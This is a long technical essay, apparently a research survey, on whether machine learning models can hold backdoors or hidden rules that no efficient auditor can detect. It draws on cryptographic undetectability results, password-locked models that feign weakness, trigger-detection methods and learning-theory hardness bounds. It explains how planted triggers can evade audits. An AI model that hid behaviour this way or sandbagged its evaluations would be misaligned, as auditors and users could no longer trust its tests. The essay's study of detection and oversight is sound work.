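# Can models learn structure that no efficient method can detect from the outside?

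## What does it mean for structure to be hidden from every efficient method?

A machine learning model is a function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers rarely set a neural network's weights by hand. They use a training procedure, usually gradient descent, which repeatedly measures the model's error on a batch of examples and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. The result is a table of numbers, often billions of them, that performs well on average but comes with no explanation of how it works. These weights may encode a rule that nobody intended, or that one person intended and concealed, such as producing a certain output only after a particular phrase or pursuing an objective other than the advertised one. Whether an outsider could find such a rule depends on what they are allowed to examine and how much computation the search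 takes.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for loan decisions. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the firm has built in a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, say in the last digits of the requested amount. The firm sells this service to applicants. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears on special inputs, called triggers, and leaves behaviour on almost all other inputs unchanged. The UK government's AI Security Institute has a research agenda, *Information Theory and Cryptography*, on a similar concern, that AI systems may behave well in training and testing but cause harm once particular conditions arise in use.

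### The learner, the auditor and what the auditor may see

The learner is the training procedure together with everything it receives, including data, labels, starting weights and random numbers. The auditor is anyone who examines the finished model from the outside to find hidden structure. A method is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, n, which might be the length of the input or of a secret key. For n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million steps. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which would take about 40,000 years on a machine doing a billion billion steps a second.

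At the lowest level of access, the auditor sees a sample of the inputs the model happened to receive and the outputs it gave. With black-box access, the auditor can choose the inputs. White-box access, as *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) uses the term, adds the weights, the activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes on the way to an output), the gradients and the freedom to train the model further. The same paper uses "outside-the-box access" to mean access to the record of training, such as the data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also lists checkpoint histories, which are copies of the model saved earlier in training.

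Real auditors tend to sit low on this ladder. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get only black-box access, and days rather than weeks to use it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a recent case with even narrower access. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, in six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked from seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. How much limited access matters depends on the task. In Goyal and colleagues' experiments on small classifiers, extra data and computing improved estimates of unfairness between two groups more than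 deeper access did, but access was decisive for catching a developer who passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another.

### Undetectability as a guessing game

Cryptographers make "nobody can tell" precise with a game. Someone flips a fair coin. On heads they draw an object from the null distribution, for example a model from honest training. On tails they draw one from the planted distribution, a model with hidden structure. The auditor receives the object Z, runs a test A on it, and the test outputs 1 for "planted" or 0 for "clean". The advantage of the test is

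Adv(A) = | Pr[A(Z) = 1, Z planted] − Pr[A(Z) = 1, Z null] |,

where each probability is taken over draws from the distribution named. A test that outputs 1 on 70% of planted models and on 60% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.1, and its user wins the game 55% of the time. Pure guessing has an advantage of zero and wins half the time.

Structure is undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage, meaning one that eventually falls below 1/p(n) for every polynomial p. An advantage of 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n¹⁰ is not. An auditor with an advantage of 1/n¹⁰ could reach near certainty by running the test on polynomially many fresh draws from the same source and pooling the results, whereas a negligible advantage stays negligible after polynomially many repetitions. The definition gets stronger as tests are allowed more access to the model. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor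 black-box undetectable when it defeats every efficient test that can only query the model, and white-box undetectable when it also defeats tests that read the model's complete description, including its weights.

Undetectability is a property of a pair of distributions rather than of a single model, so a claim of it depends on what counts as honest training. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024), for instance, takes as its baseline a developer who scrambles every model before release to protect trade secrets. Its backdoored models are hard to distinguish from other scrambled models, but not necessarily from ordinary ones. The definition also concerns behavior as n grows, so by itself it gives no guarantee at any fixed small size. Proofs that a construction meets the definition assume that some computational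 problem is hard, as Kalavasis and colleagues say of cryptographic constructions in general.

### Detecting, reconstructing, eliciting, removing

An auditor might want any of four things, and success at one does not bring the others.

Detecting hidden structure means showing that it exists. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a language model that repeats a hostile sentence whenever a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest among suspected triggers. None of these phrases set off the behaviour, but they indicated roughly what the trigger was.

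Reconstruction means recovering the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) uses lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1023, where a list is a trigger if the number at one secret position is 512 or more. Given enough lists labeled as trigger or non-trigger, an auditor can check each of the 16 positions and keep the one that fits the labels.

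Eliciting a behaviour means making it appear, with or without the rule. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Roger (2024) trained language models to show certain skills only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Further training on a few good demonstrations often restored the skills without the password.

A user can remove a hidden behaviour without finding it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. Their example is a program that adds numbers modulo n but errs on a random 15% of inputs. Instead of having it compute x + y directly, the user picks a random u, has it compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. Each of the three calls goes wrong about 15% of the time, so the final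 result is wrong at most about 45% of the time. Taking a majority vote over many choices of u makes an error very unlikely, even though the user never learns which inputs were bad.

### Rare behaviour and hidden behaviour

An auditor may miss a trigger because it is rare. If a random input is a trigger with probability p, then m independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)ᵐ, which is close to e^(−pm). This falls to 5% when pm reaches about 3. An auditor therefore needs about 3/p samples for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, which is 300,000 samples for p = 10⁻⁵ and 3 billion for p = 10⁻⁹. Deployment can easily reach these numbers even when testing does not. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model may look safe in a small trial and still give out dangerous information when it handles billions of requests.

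Random sampling requires that much computation, but an auditor who can see inside the model may need less. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied small language models and outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which they had measured with about 4.3 billion samples each time. They then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for random sampling to detect these outputs. One method splits the activations from each run into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different runs, which turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. It beat random sampling, as did methods that search for inputs likely to produce the output. But recombining the parts can introduce errors because uncorrelated parts need not be independent. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with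 Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that this method tends to overestimate the probabilities of the rarest events.

Reading a model's weights can sometimes reveal hidden structure without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, computed a statistic from the weights of two small language models and recovered an exact word fragment of the trigger phrase in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. Kalavasis and colleagues imagine a plainer case, in which a model obeys anyone whose input contains a fixed password in its least significant bits. Random sampling would need about 10³⁹ inputs to hit a 128-bit password, but anyone who opens the code can read it.

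Computational hiding is stronger because no efficient method can detect the structure, even with access to the weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that backdoors of this kind exist for certain simple networks, under standard cryptographic assumptions. A rule can look like noise to every efficient method even if it applies to half of all inputs.

### The secret parity

The standard example of such a rule is parity, which depends on a fixed, secret subset S of the n positions in a string of bits. The rule labels a string 1 if the positions in S contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. For example, if n = 6 and S = {2, 3, 5}, the string 101101 has 0, 1 and 0 in those positions, so its label is 1. Flipping the fifth bit would change the label to 0, while flipping the first bit instead would leave it at 1, because position 1 is not in S.

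Someone who does not know S can work it out from a few labelled strings:

| String | Label | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 110000 | 1 | exactly one of positions 1 and 2 is in S |
| 111000 | 0 | adding position 3 changed the label, so 3 is in S |
| 011000 | 0 | 2 and 3 cancel, so 2 is in S, and therefore 1 is not |
| 001100 | 1 | 3 is in S, so 4 is not |
| 000110 | 1 | 4 is not in S, so 5 is |
| 000011 | 1 | 5 is in S, so 6 is not |

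This is elimination from school algebra, done modulo 2, and it takes at most about n³ steps. But one wrong label can ruin the result. If the second row read 1 instead of 0, the same reasoning would yield {1, 4, 6}, which is wrong at every position. With six bits, the auditor can collect more strings and test all 64 possible subsets against them. There are 2¹²⁸ subsets for 128 bits, and cryptographers believe that no efficient method finds S from random examples when a constant fraction of the labels is wrong.

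A nearly correct guess doesn't help either. The guess {2, 3} gets two of the three positions right, but it agrees with the true labels on exactly 32 of the 64 strings, as does every other wrong guess. Parity therefore gives a natural pair of distributions for the guessing game. Both contain random strings, but the labels are coin flips in the null distribution and come from a secret parity, with some flipped, in the planted distribution.

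The parity is easy to find with query access to a model that computes it. An auditor needs only six queries, 100000, 010000 and so on, and each answer shows whether the parity includes that position. Access to the weights can also reveal hidden structure. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues describe a backdoor that divides the input into n groups and activates only if the parity of every group matches a secret bit. If the secret bits are random, any given input activates the backdoor with probability 2⁻ⁿ, but an auditor who inspects the network's structure can see the mechanism.

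A class of functions is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if a single algorithm can learn every function f in the class from random labelled examples, whatever the distribution of inputs. The algorithm must run in time polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ and, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce a hypothesis h that disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs. Parities with correct labels meet this definition because Gaussian elimination can learn them. Kaneko notes that gradient descent fails on them, so an auditor with the right algorithm can learn a parity that a model trained by gradient descent cannot.

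Pseudorandom functions are at the other extreme. Anyone with such a function's secret key can compute it quickly, but an efficient observer without the key cannot tell its outputs from those of a truly random function, even if the observer chooses the inputs. No efficient algorithm can PAC learn these functions. A hypothesis that predicted 90% of new outputs would distinguish the function from a random one, whose new outputs, like coin flips, nobody can predict more than half the time. As Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) recall in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, cryptographers can build pseudorandom functions from any one-way function (one that is easy to compute but hard to invert).

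### The puzzle

If training produced a model with a rule of this kind inside it, an auditor with the same inputs and enough computing power could acquire the same function by repeating the training. Gradient descent is itself an efficient method. It takes a feasible number of steps and works from a definite list of inputs: examples, labels, code, starting weights and random numbers. An auditor who had all of these could run the procedure again and arrive at the same model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes access in these terms, saying that, resources aside, stronger access brings the auditor closer to being able to reproduce the system from scratch.

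A second copy of a model is no easier to read than the first, so an auditor who has never seen a trigger may have both and still not know what to look for. But by this argument, if the learner or whoever built the model can do something that an efficient auditor cannot, one of them had something that the auditor lacks. It may be a secret key, a rigged set of random numbers, weights written in directly, or just a collection of inputs already marked as triggers. Kaneko proved that when a rule enters training only through labels, an auditor with as many labelled examples can learn it as well as the model did.

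## What can gradient descent learn?

Gradient descent learns from averages, because each step depends only on how the average error over a batch changes with the weights. Elimination, which solved the six-bit parity, instead uses each string and its exact label. Learning theorists study the limits of learning from averages with a model in which the learner receives nothing else.

### Statistical queries

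Michael Kearns introduced the model in the 1990s to design learning algorithms that tolerate wrong labels, as Reyzin (2020) recounts in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*. The learner gets no examples. Instead it submits a statistical query (SQ), which consists of a function q(x, y) of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and a tolerance t. An oracle, an idealised stand-in for the data, returns some number v with

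| v − E[q(x, y)] | ≤ t,

where E[q(x, y)] is the true average over all labelled inputs. The oracle may return any number in this range, including the least helpful one. If the label has a correlation of 0.004 with the third bit and t is 0.01, the answer may be 0. An SQ algorithm is efficient if it makes polynomially many queries, can compute each of them in polynomial time, and never needs a tolerance smaller than 1 over a polynomial.

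The condition on t is there because greater accuracy requires more examples. Estimating an average to within t takes on the order of 1/t² random examples, so a tolerance of 0.001 requires about a million. A learner with enough examples can therefore answer the oracle's queries itself, so every class an efficient SQ algorithm can learn is also PAC learnable. Random label errors do little harm. If 10% of labels flip at random, every correlation with the label shrinks to 0.8 of its value, and a learner who knows the error rate can divide by 0.8 to recover the original.

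Gradient descent fits this description closely. The derivative of the error with respect to one weight is a function of the input and the label, and its average over a batch answers one query. A network with a million weights, trained for a thousand steps, thus makes a billion queries. The answers are inexact because a batch of b examples misses the true average by about 1/√b and the computer rounds each gradient to some precision ρ. In *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) proved that if bρ² exceeds a constant times the logarithm of the number of queries, an SQ algorithm with tolerance ρ/8 can do anything that training can. With batches that large, the sampling error is small compared with the rounding error, so an oracle's answers could replace the real gradients. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*,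 Abbe and Sandon (2020) derived a comparable limit for gradient descent that uses the whole data distribution at every step but has some random noise in each gradient.

### The parity bound

The argument is shorter if bits and labels take the values +1 and −1. The parity over a set S is then the product of the bits in S, written χ_S(x). Multiply two different parities, χ_S and χ_S′, and the positions they share drop out, because (−1)² = 1. What remains is the parity over the positions that belong to only one of the sets. There is at least one such position, and flipping it reverses the sign of the product. All inputs therefore fall into pairs that cancel, and

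E[χ_S(x) χ_S′(x)] = 0 whenever S ≠ S′.

Now take any query. A label has only two possible values, so the learner can always split q(x, y) into g(x) + y·h(x), where g ignores the label and h(x) is half of q(x, 1) − q(x, −1). The answer then depends on the secret set only through the correlation c_S = E[h(x) χ_S(x)]. Since the parities are uncorrelated and each has an average square of 1, they behave like perpendicular vectors of length 1, and the theorem of Pythagoras gives

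Σ_S c_S² ≤ E[h(x)²] ≤ 1.

If N of the parities each have a correlation with h of at least t in absolute value, they contribute at least N·t² to this sum, so N is at most 1/t². For every other parity, the oracle can give the same answer, the average of g. The learner then finds out only that the secret is not one of those N parities.

With 50 bits there are 2⁵⁰ candidates, about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. At a tolerance of t = 0.001, each query rules out at most a million of them, so the learner needs about a billion queries. At a tolerance of about one in a million, it needs only about a thousand queries, but each requires about a trillion examples. In either case, the number of queries times 1/t² must be about 2ⁿ, where n is the number of bits. Modern hardware can handle a billion queries, but with 100 bits and t = 0.001 the learner would need about 10²⁴.

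The argument extends to any class with many nearly uncorrelated functions. The SQ dimension of a class is the largest d such that it contains d functions whose pairwise correlations are all at most 1/d in size. Blum and colleagues proved in 1994 that a learner with tolerance t needs at least (dt² − 1)/2 queries to do noticeably better than guessing. For parities, d = 2ⁿ. Reyzin lists other classes that are hard to learn because they can encode parities, including decision trees and finite automata, which read a string one symbol at a time with a fixed amount of memory. Conversely, if d is only polynomial, a learner can query the target's correlation with each of the d functions and find one that predicts better than chance. At least one correlation must exceed 1/d, since otherwise the target could have been added to the collection.

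### Sparse parities in practice

A parity over a few bits is much easier to learn. If the learner knows that S has k members, only about nᵏ candidates remain (for fixed k), and the same argument shows that the number of queries divided by t² must be at least of order nᵏ. For 3 positions out of 50, there are 19,600 candidates. In principle, 25 random examples are almost always enough to rule out all but the right one, so the difficulty is in the search.

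In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) tested how close ordinary training comes to this bound. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a fresh random batch, to train networks on strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits with secret sets of two, three and four positions. The networks included single neurons with wave-shaped responses and two-layer networks 10 to 1,000 neurons wide. For every combination of network, starting distribution, loss function and batch size from 1 to 1,024, training succeeded with at least one learning rate in at least 5 of 25 attempts. Small transformers also succeeded, but only with batches of 16 or more.

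The number of steps grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k, and stayed below 100,000. This is close to the form of the bound, since the exponent depends on the size of the secret set, while an unrestricted search would take about 2ⁿ steps. But the exponent was not exactly k and got worse on longer strings, so the near match holds only for small problems.

During training, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell abruptly. The evidence suggests that this was not a blind search that eventually got lucky. A blind search is most likely to succeed at the beginning, but Barak and colleagues saw no success much earlier than the median in a million runs. The time to success also depended mostly on the starting weights and hardly on which examples the network saw. Widening the network would speed up a blind search by running more attempts in parallel, but in practice the benefit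 soon stopped.

Suppose the label is x₁x₂, a parity of two bits, and a single neuron starts with all its weights equal to 1, so that it is active when at least half the bits are +1. The gradient for weight i measures how well the label times xᵢ correlates with the majority of the bits. For i = 1 the product is x₁x₂x₁ = x₂, a single bit, which agrees with the majority more often than not. For i = 3 the product is x₁x₂x₃, a parity of three bits, which barely correlates with the majority. With 51 bits, the two correlations are about 0.11 and 0.002 in size. The first gradient is therefore about fifty times larger on the two relevant weights than on the others, even though no single bit predicts the label.

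Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap. For larger k it shrinks like n^(−(k−1)/2), and a learner has to average over about nᵏ⁻¹ examples to detect it. They proved that a two-layer network with particular starting weights learns the parity from batches of order nᵏ (up to a logarithm) in a number of steps that depends only modestly on n. The proof does not cover small batches, although these also worked in the experiments. They also proved that an idealised network, which multiplies k linear functions of separate blocks of the input, learns the parity at any batch size. In a continuous-time version of training, this network's error stays above 49% for nearly all of the training time.

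This slow accumulation can be measured in the weights. Barak and colleagues tracked what they call a hidden progress measure, the distance the weights had moved from their starting values. It rose steadily while the error curve was flat, and it also distinguished these runs from training on random labels.

### Which structures are easier

Sparse functions that involve the same number of bits can differ greatly in cost. In *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries*, Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro (2024) compare two functions of four secret positions among d:

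y₁ = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄

y₂ = x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₄ + x₁x₃x₄ + x₂x₃x₄

Suppose there are d = 100 bits. For y₁, a learner can query the label's correlation with each bit and find that only x₁ correlates with it. It then queries the product of x₁ and each remaining bit to find x₂, and two more rounds give x₃ and x₄, for a total of at most 100 + 99 + 98 + 97 = 394 queries. For y₂, no single bit or pair correlates with the label, so the learner has to search among the 161,700 possible triples to find any correlation.

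The first function is a staircase, in which each term adds one new position to those already found. *The merged-staircase property* (2022) defines the general condition, which is that a function's terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new position. The paper shows that this condition is necessary and nearly sufficient for a two-layer network to learn the function from a number of examples proportional to d. Joshi and colleagues use a more general measure, the leap, which is the largest number of positions that a learner must find at once. The leap is 1 for y₁ and 3 for y₂.

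The comparison changes with the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces:

| Type of learner | Queries for y₁ | Queries for y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, later queries can use earlier answers | order d | order d³ |
| Squared error, all queries fixed in advance | order d⁴ | order d³ |
| Absolute error, with or without earlier answers | order d | order d |

The choice of loss explains the last row. With squared error, the gradient contains the label, and the product y₂·x₁ averages to zero over the 16 settings of the four relevant bits. With absolute error, the gradient contains only the sign of the difference between prediction and label. For a network that starts by predicting zero, this is effectively the sign of y₂, which has a correlation of −1/8 with each of the four bits. One hundred queries with a tolerance below 1/16 are then enough to find all four. Changing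 the loss does not help with parity, because parity labels take only two values and rescaling them adds no information.

A similar scale exists for continuous inputs. In a single-index model, the input is a list of d independent Gaussian numbers, and the label is f(z), where z is the component of the input along one hidden direction. The Hermite polynomials, which begin z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z, are uncorrelated with one another when z is Gaussian. The information exponent p of f is the lowest degree of a Hermite polynomial that f correlates with. According to *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), SGD that uses each example only once needs about dᵖ⁻¹ examples when p is above 2. For f(z) = z³ − 3z, p is 3, so with d = 1,000 it needs about a million examples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

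But this function exceeds 2 only when z exceeds 2, so a learner can find the hidden direction by averaging the inputs of the examples with labels above 2. This takes a number of examples roughly proportional to d. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (2024) therefore defines a generative exponent, the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can produce, which is 1 for this function. For generative exponent s, SQ algorithms that run in polynomial time need about d^(s/2) or d examples, whichever is larger. *The Generative Leap* (2025) extends the idea to labels that depend on several hidden directions.

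Gradient methods can reach this efficiency with modest changes. Taking two steps on the same batch already effectively transforms the labels, and *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) relates the resources needed to train a two-layer network to the generative exponent. In *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) also perturb the weights at random before computing each gradient, and prove that this method matches the SQ bound up to logarithmic factors. For f(z) = z² exp(−z²), whose generative exponent is 4, their simulations needed about d² examples, whereas plain SGD needs about d³. A lower bound for gradient descent can therefore depend heavily on the loss and on whether training reuses data.

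### Where the bound stops applying

The SQ oracle may give the least helpful answer within its tolerance, but a real batch gives an average over b actual examples, and a learner with precise enough gradients can recover those examples. In a batch of 100, the share of strings that begin with 1 is a whole number of hundredths, so a learner that knows it to within 1/200 can round it to the exact count. The learner asks about longer and longer prefixes, on fresh batches, until only one string in the batch matches. It can then work out the rest of that string and its label from the remaining averages. With enough recovered examples, it can run any algorithm, including elimination.

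Abbe and Sandon first proved such a result for batches of one example, by designing a network on which SGD imitates any efficient learning algorithm, including those that learn parities, even with limited noise in the gradients. Abbe and colleagues extended it to every batch size b and precision ρ with bρ < 1/8, so a batch of 1,000 needs gradients accurate to about 13 binary digits. For ρ = 0.001, SGD can imitate these algorithms with batches of fewer than 125 examples, while batches well above a million reduce training to statistical queries, and it is not known what happens between those sizes.

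The designer of these networks does not need to know the secret set, but has to choose the architecture and starting weights so that gradient steps carry out elimination. The networks that engineers ordinarily train are not set up this way. A standard fully connected network treats all input positions alike, so shuffling the positions shuffles its weights to match but otherwise leaves training unchanged. Abbe and Boix-Adsera (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, used this symmetry to prove limits on what noisy gradient descent can learn with many common architectures. Under cryptographic assumptions, they also proved hardness results for fully connected networks trained by SGD.

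SQ bounds can also be too pessimistic about ordinary training. In *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, Barzilai and Shamir (2026) give the example of a label equal to one of d input bits. If the oracle returns whole vectors and its error can have length up to t, finding the bit takes at least t²d/2 queries. SGD on a suitable small network finds it in about log d steps, because sampling noise spreads over all the coordinates, while an oracle can put its entire error on the one that matters.

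Barzilai and Shamir therefore proved limits for plain SGD with its real sampling noise. Each update moves a neuron's weights by some multiple of the current input. If the gradient contains almost no information about the hidden direction, the updates add up to something like a random walk in d dimensions, and the weights' alignment with any fixed direction stays near 1/√d, or 0.01 for d = 10,000. This small alignment keeps the signal in the gradient small too. The argument requires that a few exceptionally large updates do not dominate the walk, which Barzilai and Shamir proved for two-layer networks with common response functions but had to assume for deeper networks.

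Gradient descent struggles to learn a rapidly oscillating sine of the input's component along a hidden direction, a continuous relative of parity. With small learning rates and a loss that rewards correlation with the label, a two-layer network of polynomial width makes almost no progress for at least exp(d^(1/3)) steps once d is large enough. This expression grows faster than any polynomial, but slowly at first. It is only about 22,000 for d = 1,000 and about 10⁴³ for d = 1,000,000. A second result confirms that learning takes about dᵖ⁻¹ examples for information exponent p > 2. The argument doesn't apply to the network of Abbe and Sandon because some of its gradients vanish during training, which violates the condition on large updates. It is an open question whether only contrived networks violate this condition.

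### The direction of the gap

These limits apply to the learner, but an auditor can use individual examples instead of averages. If each label is the correct parity of a secret set of bits in a 50-bit string, 60 random examples give 60 linear equations in 50 unknowns, which determine the secret set more than 99.9% of the time. Gaussian elimination then takes about 50³ = 125,000 elementary steps. An SQ learner with a tolerance of 0.001 would need about a billion averages, each over about a million examples. The same 60 examples also show that a parity is present, since random labels would fit a parity less than once in a thousand times. An auditor with data can therefore easily recognise a structure that gradient descent on an ordinary network cannot feasibly learn once the strings are somewhat longer.

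An SQ bound alone therefore gives the learner no advantage over an auditor. It applies equally to an auditor who relies on averages, and it does not restrict an auditor who uses the examples in another way. Researchers do treat such bounds as evidence that detection is hard, but this inference also needs a reason to think that no method like elimination exists for the problem.

Wrong labels provide such a reason for parity, because they make elimination fail. The fastest algorithm that Reyzin reports for parities with a constant rate of wrong labels takes 2^(O(n/log n)) steps, which is slightly better than trying every subset but far from efficient. It is still faster than statistical queries on one artificial class, parities confined to the first log n · log log n bits, which it learns in polynomial time. For sparse parities with wrong labels, researchers believe that every method needs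 on the order of n steps raised to a power proportional to k. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* reports that neural networks still learn these parities when a constant fraction of the labels is wrong. In that case, the number of steps has the same general form for gradient descent as for the best auditor.

A model trained only on labelled examples can't learn much that an auditor couldn't also learn by repeating the training. According to Abbe and colleagues, repeating T steps of SGD with batch size b takes T·b examples and polynomial time. So if a standard network computes a secret parity over 64 of 128 bits, it almost certainly did not learn it from random strings and their labels alone. Either the training included further help, such as worked intermediate steps or an easier distribution of inputs, or someone wrote the parity into the weights.

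## When is planted structure hard to detect?

A parity with some wrong labels is a planted problem, in which a detector has to distinguish data with hidden structure (the planted distribution) from data without it (the null distribution). Such problems involve no neural network and often no labels, so they show what an auditor can do with the data alone. In the best-studied ones, the data contain more than enough information to reveal the structure, but no known efficient method can detect it.

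### Planted clique

In a random graph on n vertices, a fair coin flip for each pair decides whether an edge joins them. A clique is a set of vertices in which an edge joins every pair. To sample from the planted distribution, we draw a random graph, pick k of its vertices at random, and make them a clique by adding all the missing edges between them.

A random graph already contains small cliques. The average number of cliques with k vertices is the number of ways to choose k vertices, times the chance 2^(−k(k−1)/2) that all their edges are present. For n = 10,000, this is about 12 when k = 21 and about 0.0025 when k = 22, so the largest natural clique almost always has about 21 vertices, fewer than the 27 given by the usual formula for large n, 2 log₂ n. Finding a clique of 30 would therefore be clear evidence of planting, but an exhaustive search would have to check about 4 × 10⁸⁷ sets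 of vertices.

One efficient test represents the graph as a table with +1 for each edge and −1 for each missing edge, and computes the table's largest eigenvalue, a measure of its strongest overall pattern. In a random graph with n vertices, this eigenvalue is about 2√n, or 200 for 10,000 vertices. A planted clique of k vertices raises it to about k + n/k, but only if k exceeds √n, which is 100 in this example. A clique of 150 raises it to about 217, while a clique of 90 leaves it at about 200.

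Better methods exist. According to Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, an algorithm by Deshpande and Montanari finds cliques of about 0.61√n vertices in time nearly proportional to the size of the graph. Kunisky and Mao themselves find smaller ones at a higher cost. For a graph with a million vertices, where the largest natural clique has between 30 and 40 vertices, their bounds give these figures if one ignores constants:

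| Planted clique | Fraction of √n | Running time | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 607 | 0.607 | n^2.00 | 10¹² |
| 332 | 0.332 | n^2.37 | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 152 | 0.152 | n^3.25 | 3 × 10¹⁹ |
| 76 | 0.076 | n^4.20 | 2 × 10²⁵ |

The exponent rises by about one each time the clique shrinks by half. A polynomial-time method can therefore detect a clique whose size is any fixed fraction of √n, such as 50 among 10,000 vertices, which is half of √n. The planted clique conjecture states that for every fixed ε > 0, no polynomial-time method detects a clique of size n^(1/2−ε) or less, which grows more slowly than √n. The conjecture is about what happens as n grows, so it doesn't imply that any particular graph is hard.

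Even if the conjecture is true, an exhaustive search can detect a planted clique in n^(O(log n)) steps, because it only has to examine sets of slightly more than 2 log₂ n vertices. This quasi-polynomial time grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than 2ⁿ.

### A sparse direction

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the direction in which data vary most. In sparse PCA, this direction involves only a few of the coordinates. The detector receives m samples, each a list of d numbers, from one of two distributions:

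null: x ~ N(0, I)

planted: x ~ N(0, I + θvvᵀ)

Here N(0, I) means independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1, and v is a secret vector of length 1 with k nonzero entries, each equal to 1/√k or −1/√k. The planted samples have variance 1 + θ along v.

Suppose d = 10,000, k = 50 and θ = 1. The variance doubles along v but rises by only 2% in each of the 50 relevant coordinates. A variance estimated from m samples is typically off by a fraction √(2/m), so with 5,000 samples the error is as large as the 2% rise. Making the 50 coordinates stand out among 10,000 takes perhaps 16 times as many samples. Methods that also use the correlations between coordinates need on the order of k²/θ² = 2,500 samples. A search through every set of 50 coordinates needs only about k log d/θ² = 460 samples, up to a constant, but there are about 3 × 10¹³⁵ such sets.

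Noise can create a similar gap when there are labels. In *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026), each label is a symmetric function of the input's component along a hidden direction, plus noise. With d input dimensions and a signal-to-noise ratio of λ, about d/λ examples contain enough information to find the direction. The best method in a broad class that makes repeated small updates needs about d/λ^β examples, where β depends on the function. For most functions with no quadratic component, β is 2, so a λ of 0.01 means roughly 10,000d examples instead of 100d.

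### Noisy equations

Learning with errors (LWE) extends noisy parity from bits to numbers modulo q. Each sample consists of a random list a of n numbers and one further number b:

null: b is uniformly random modulo q

planted: b = ⟨a, s⟩ + e mod q

The secret s is a list of n numbers, ⟨a, s⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and e is a small random error. With q = 17, s = (3, 5) and a = (4, 7), the sum is 12 + 35 = 47, which is 13 modulo 17. An error of 1 makes b = 14. Someone who knows s can compute b − ⟨a, s⟩ modulo 17, which is 1 here and small in every planted sample. In null samples, all 17 values are equally likely.

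Without errors, Gaussian elimination would find s from slightly more than n samples. But elimination adds multiples of equations, with multipliers as large as q, which soon spreads the errors over the whole range. When q is polynomial in n and the errors are much smaller than q, the classical attacks listed in *A quasi-polynomial time quantum algorithm for the extrapolated dihedral coset problem* (Bai, Jangir and colleagues, 2025) take time exponential in n.

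Continuous LWE (CLWE) replaces the lists of whole numbers with Gaussian inputs y and the secret list with a secret direction w:

null: z is uniformly random between 0 and 1

planted: z = γ⟨y, w⟩ + e mod 1

The number z repeats each time the input moves a distance 1/γ along w. It is similar to the rapidly oscillating sine that gradient descent struggles to learn, but with noise added. In a version without labels, the planted inputs look Gaussian in every direction except w, and along w they lie in thin, evenly spaced layers.

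A detector might guess a direction u and average cos(2π(z − γ⟨y, u⟩)) over the samples. In the null distribution the true average is 0. In the planted distribution it is

exp(−2π²(γ²|w − u|² + β²)),

where β is now the typical size of the error e. With γ = 20 and β = 0.05, the correct direction gives about 0.95, but a direction 6 degrees away gives about 3 × 10⁻³⁸. As with parity, a nearly correct guess is worthless. In 100 dimensions, a detector would have to try more than 10⁹⁸ directions to be sure of getting within 6 degrees.

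### Detecting without finding

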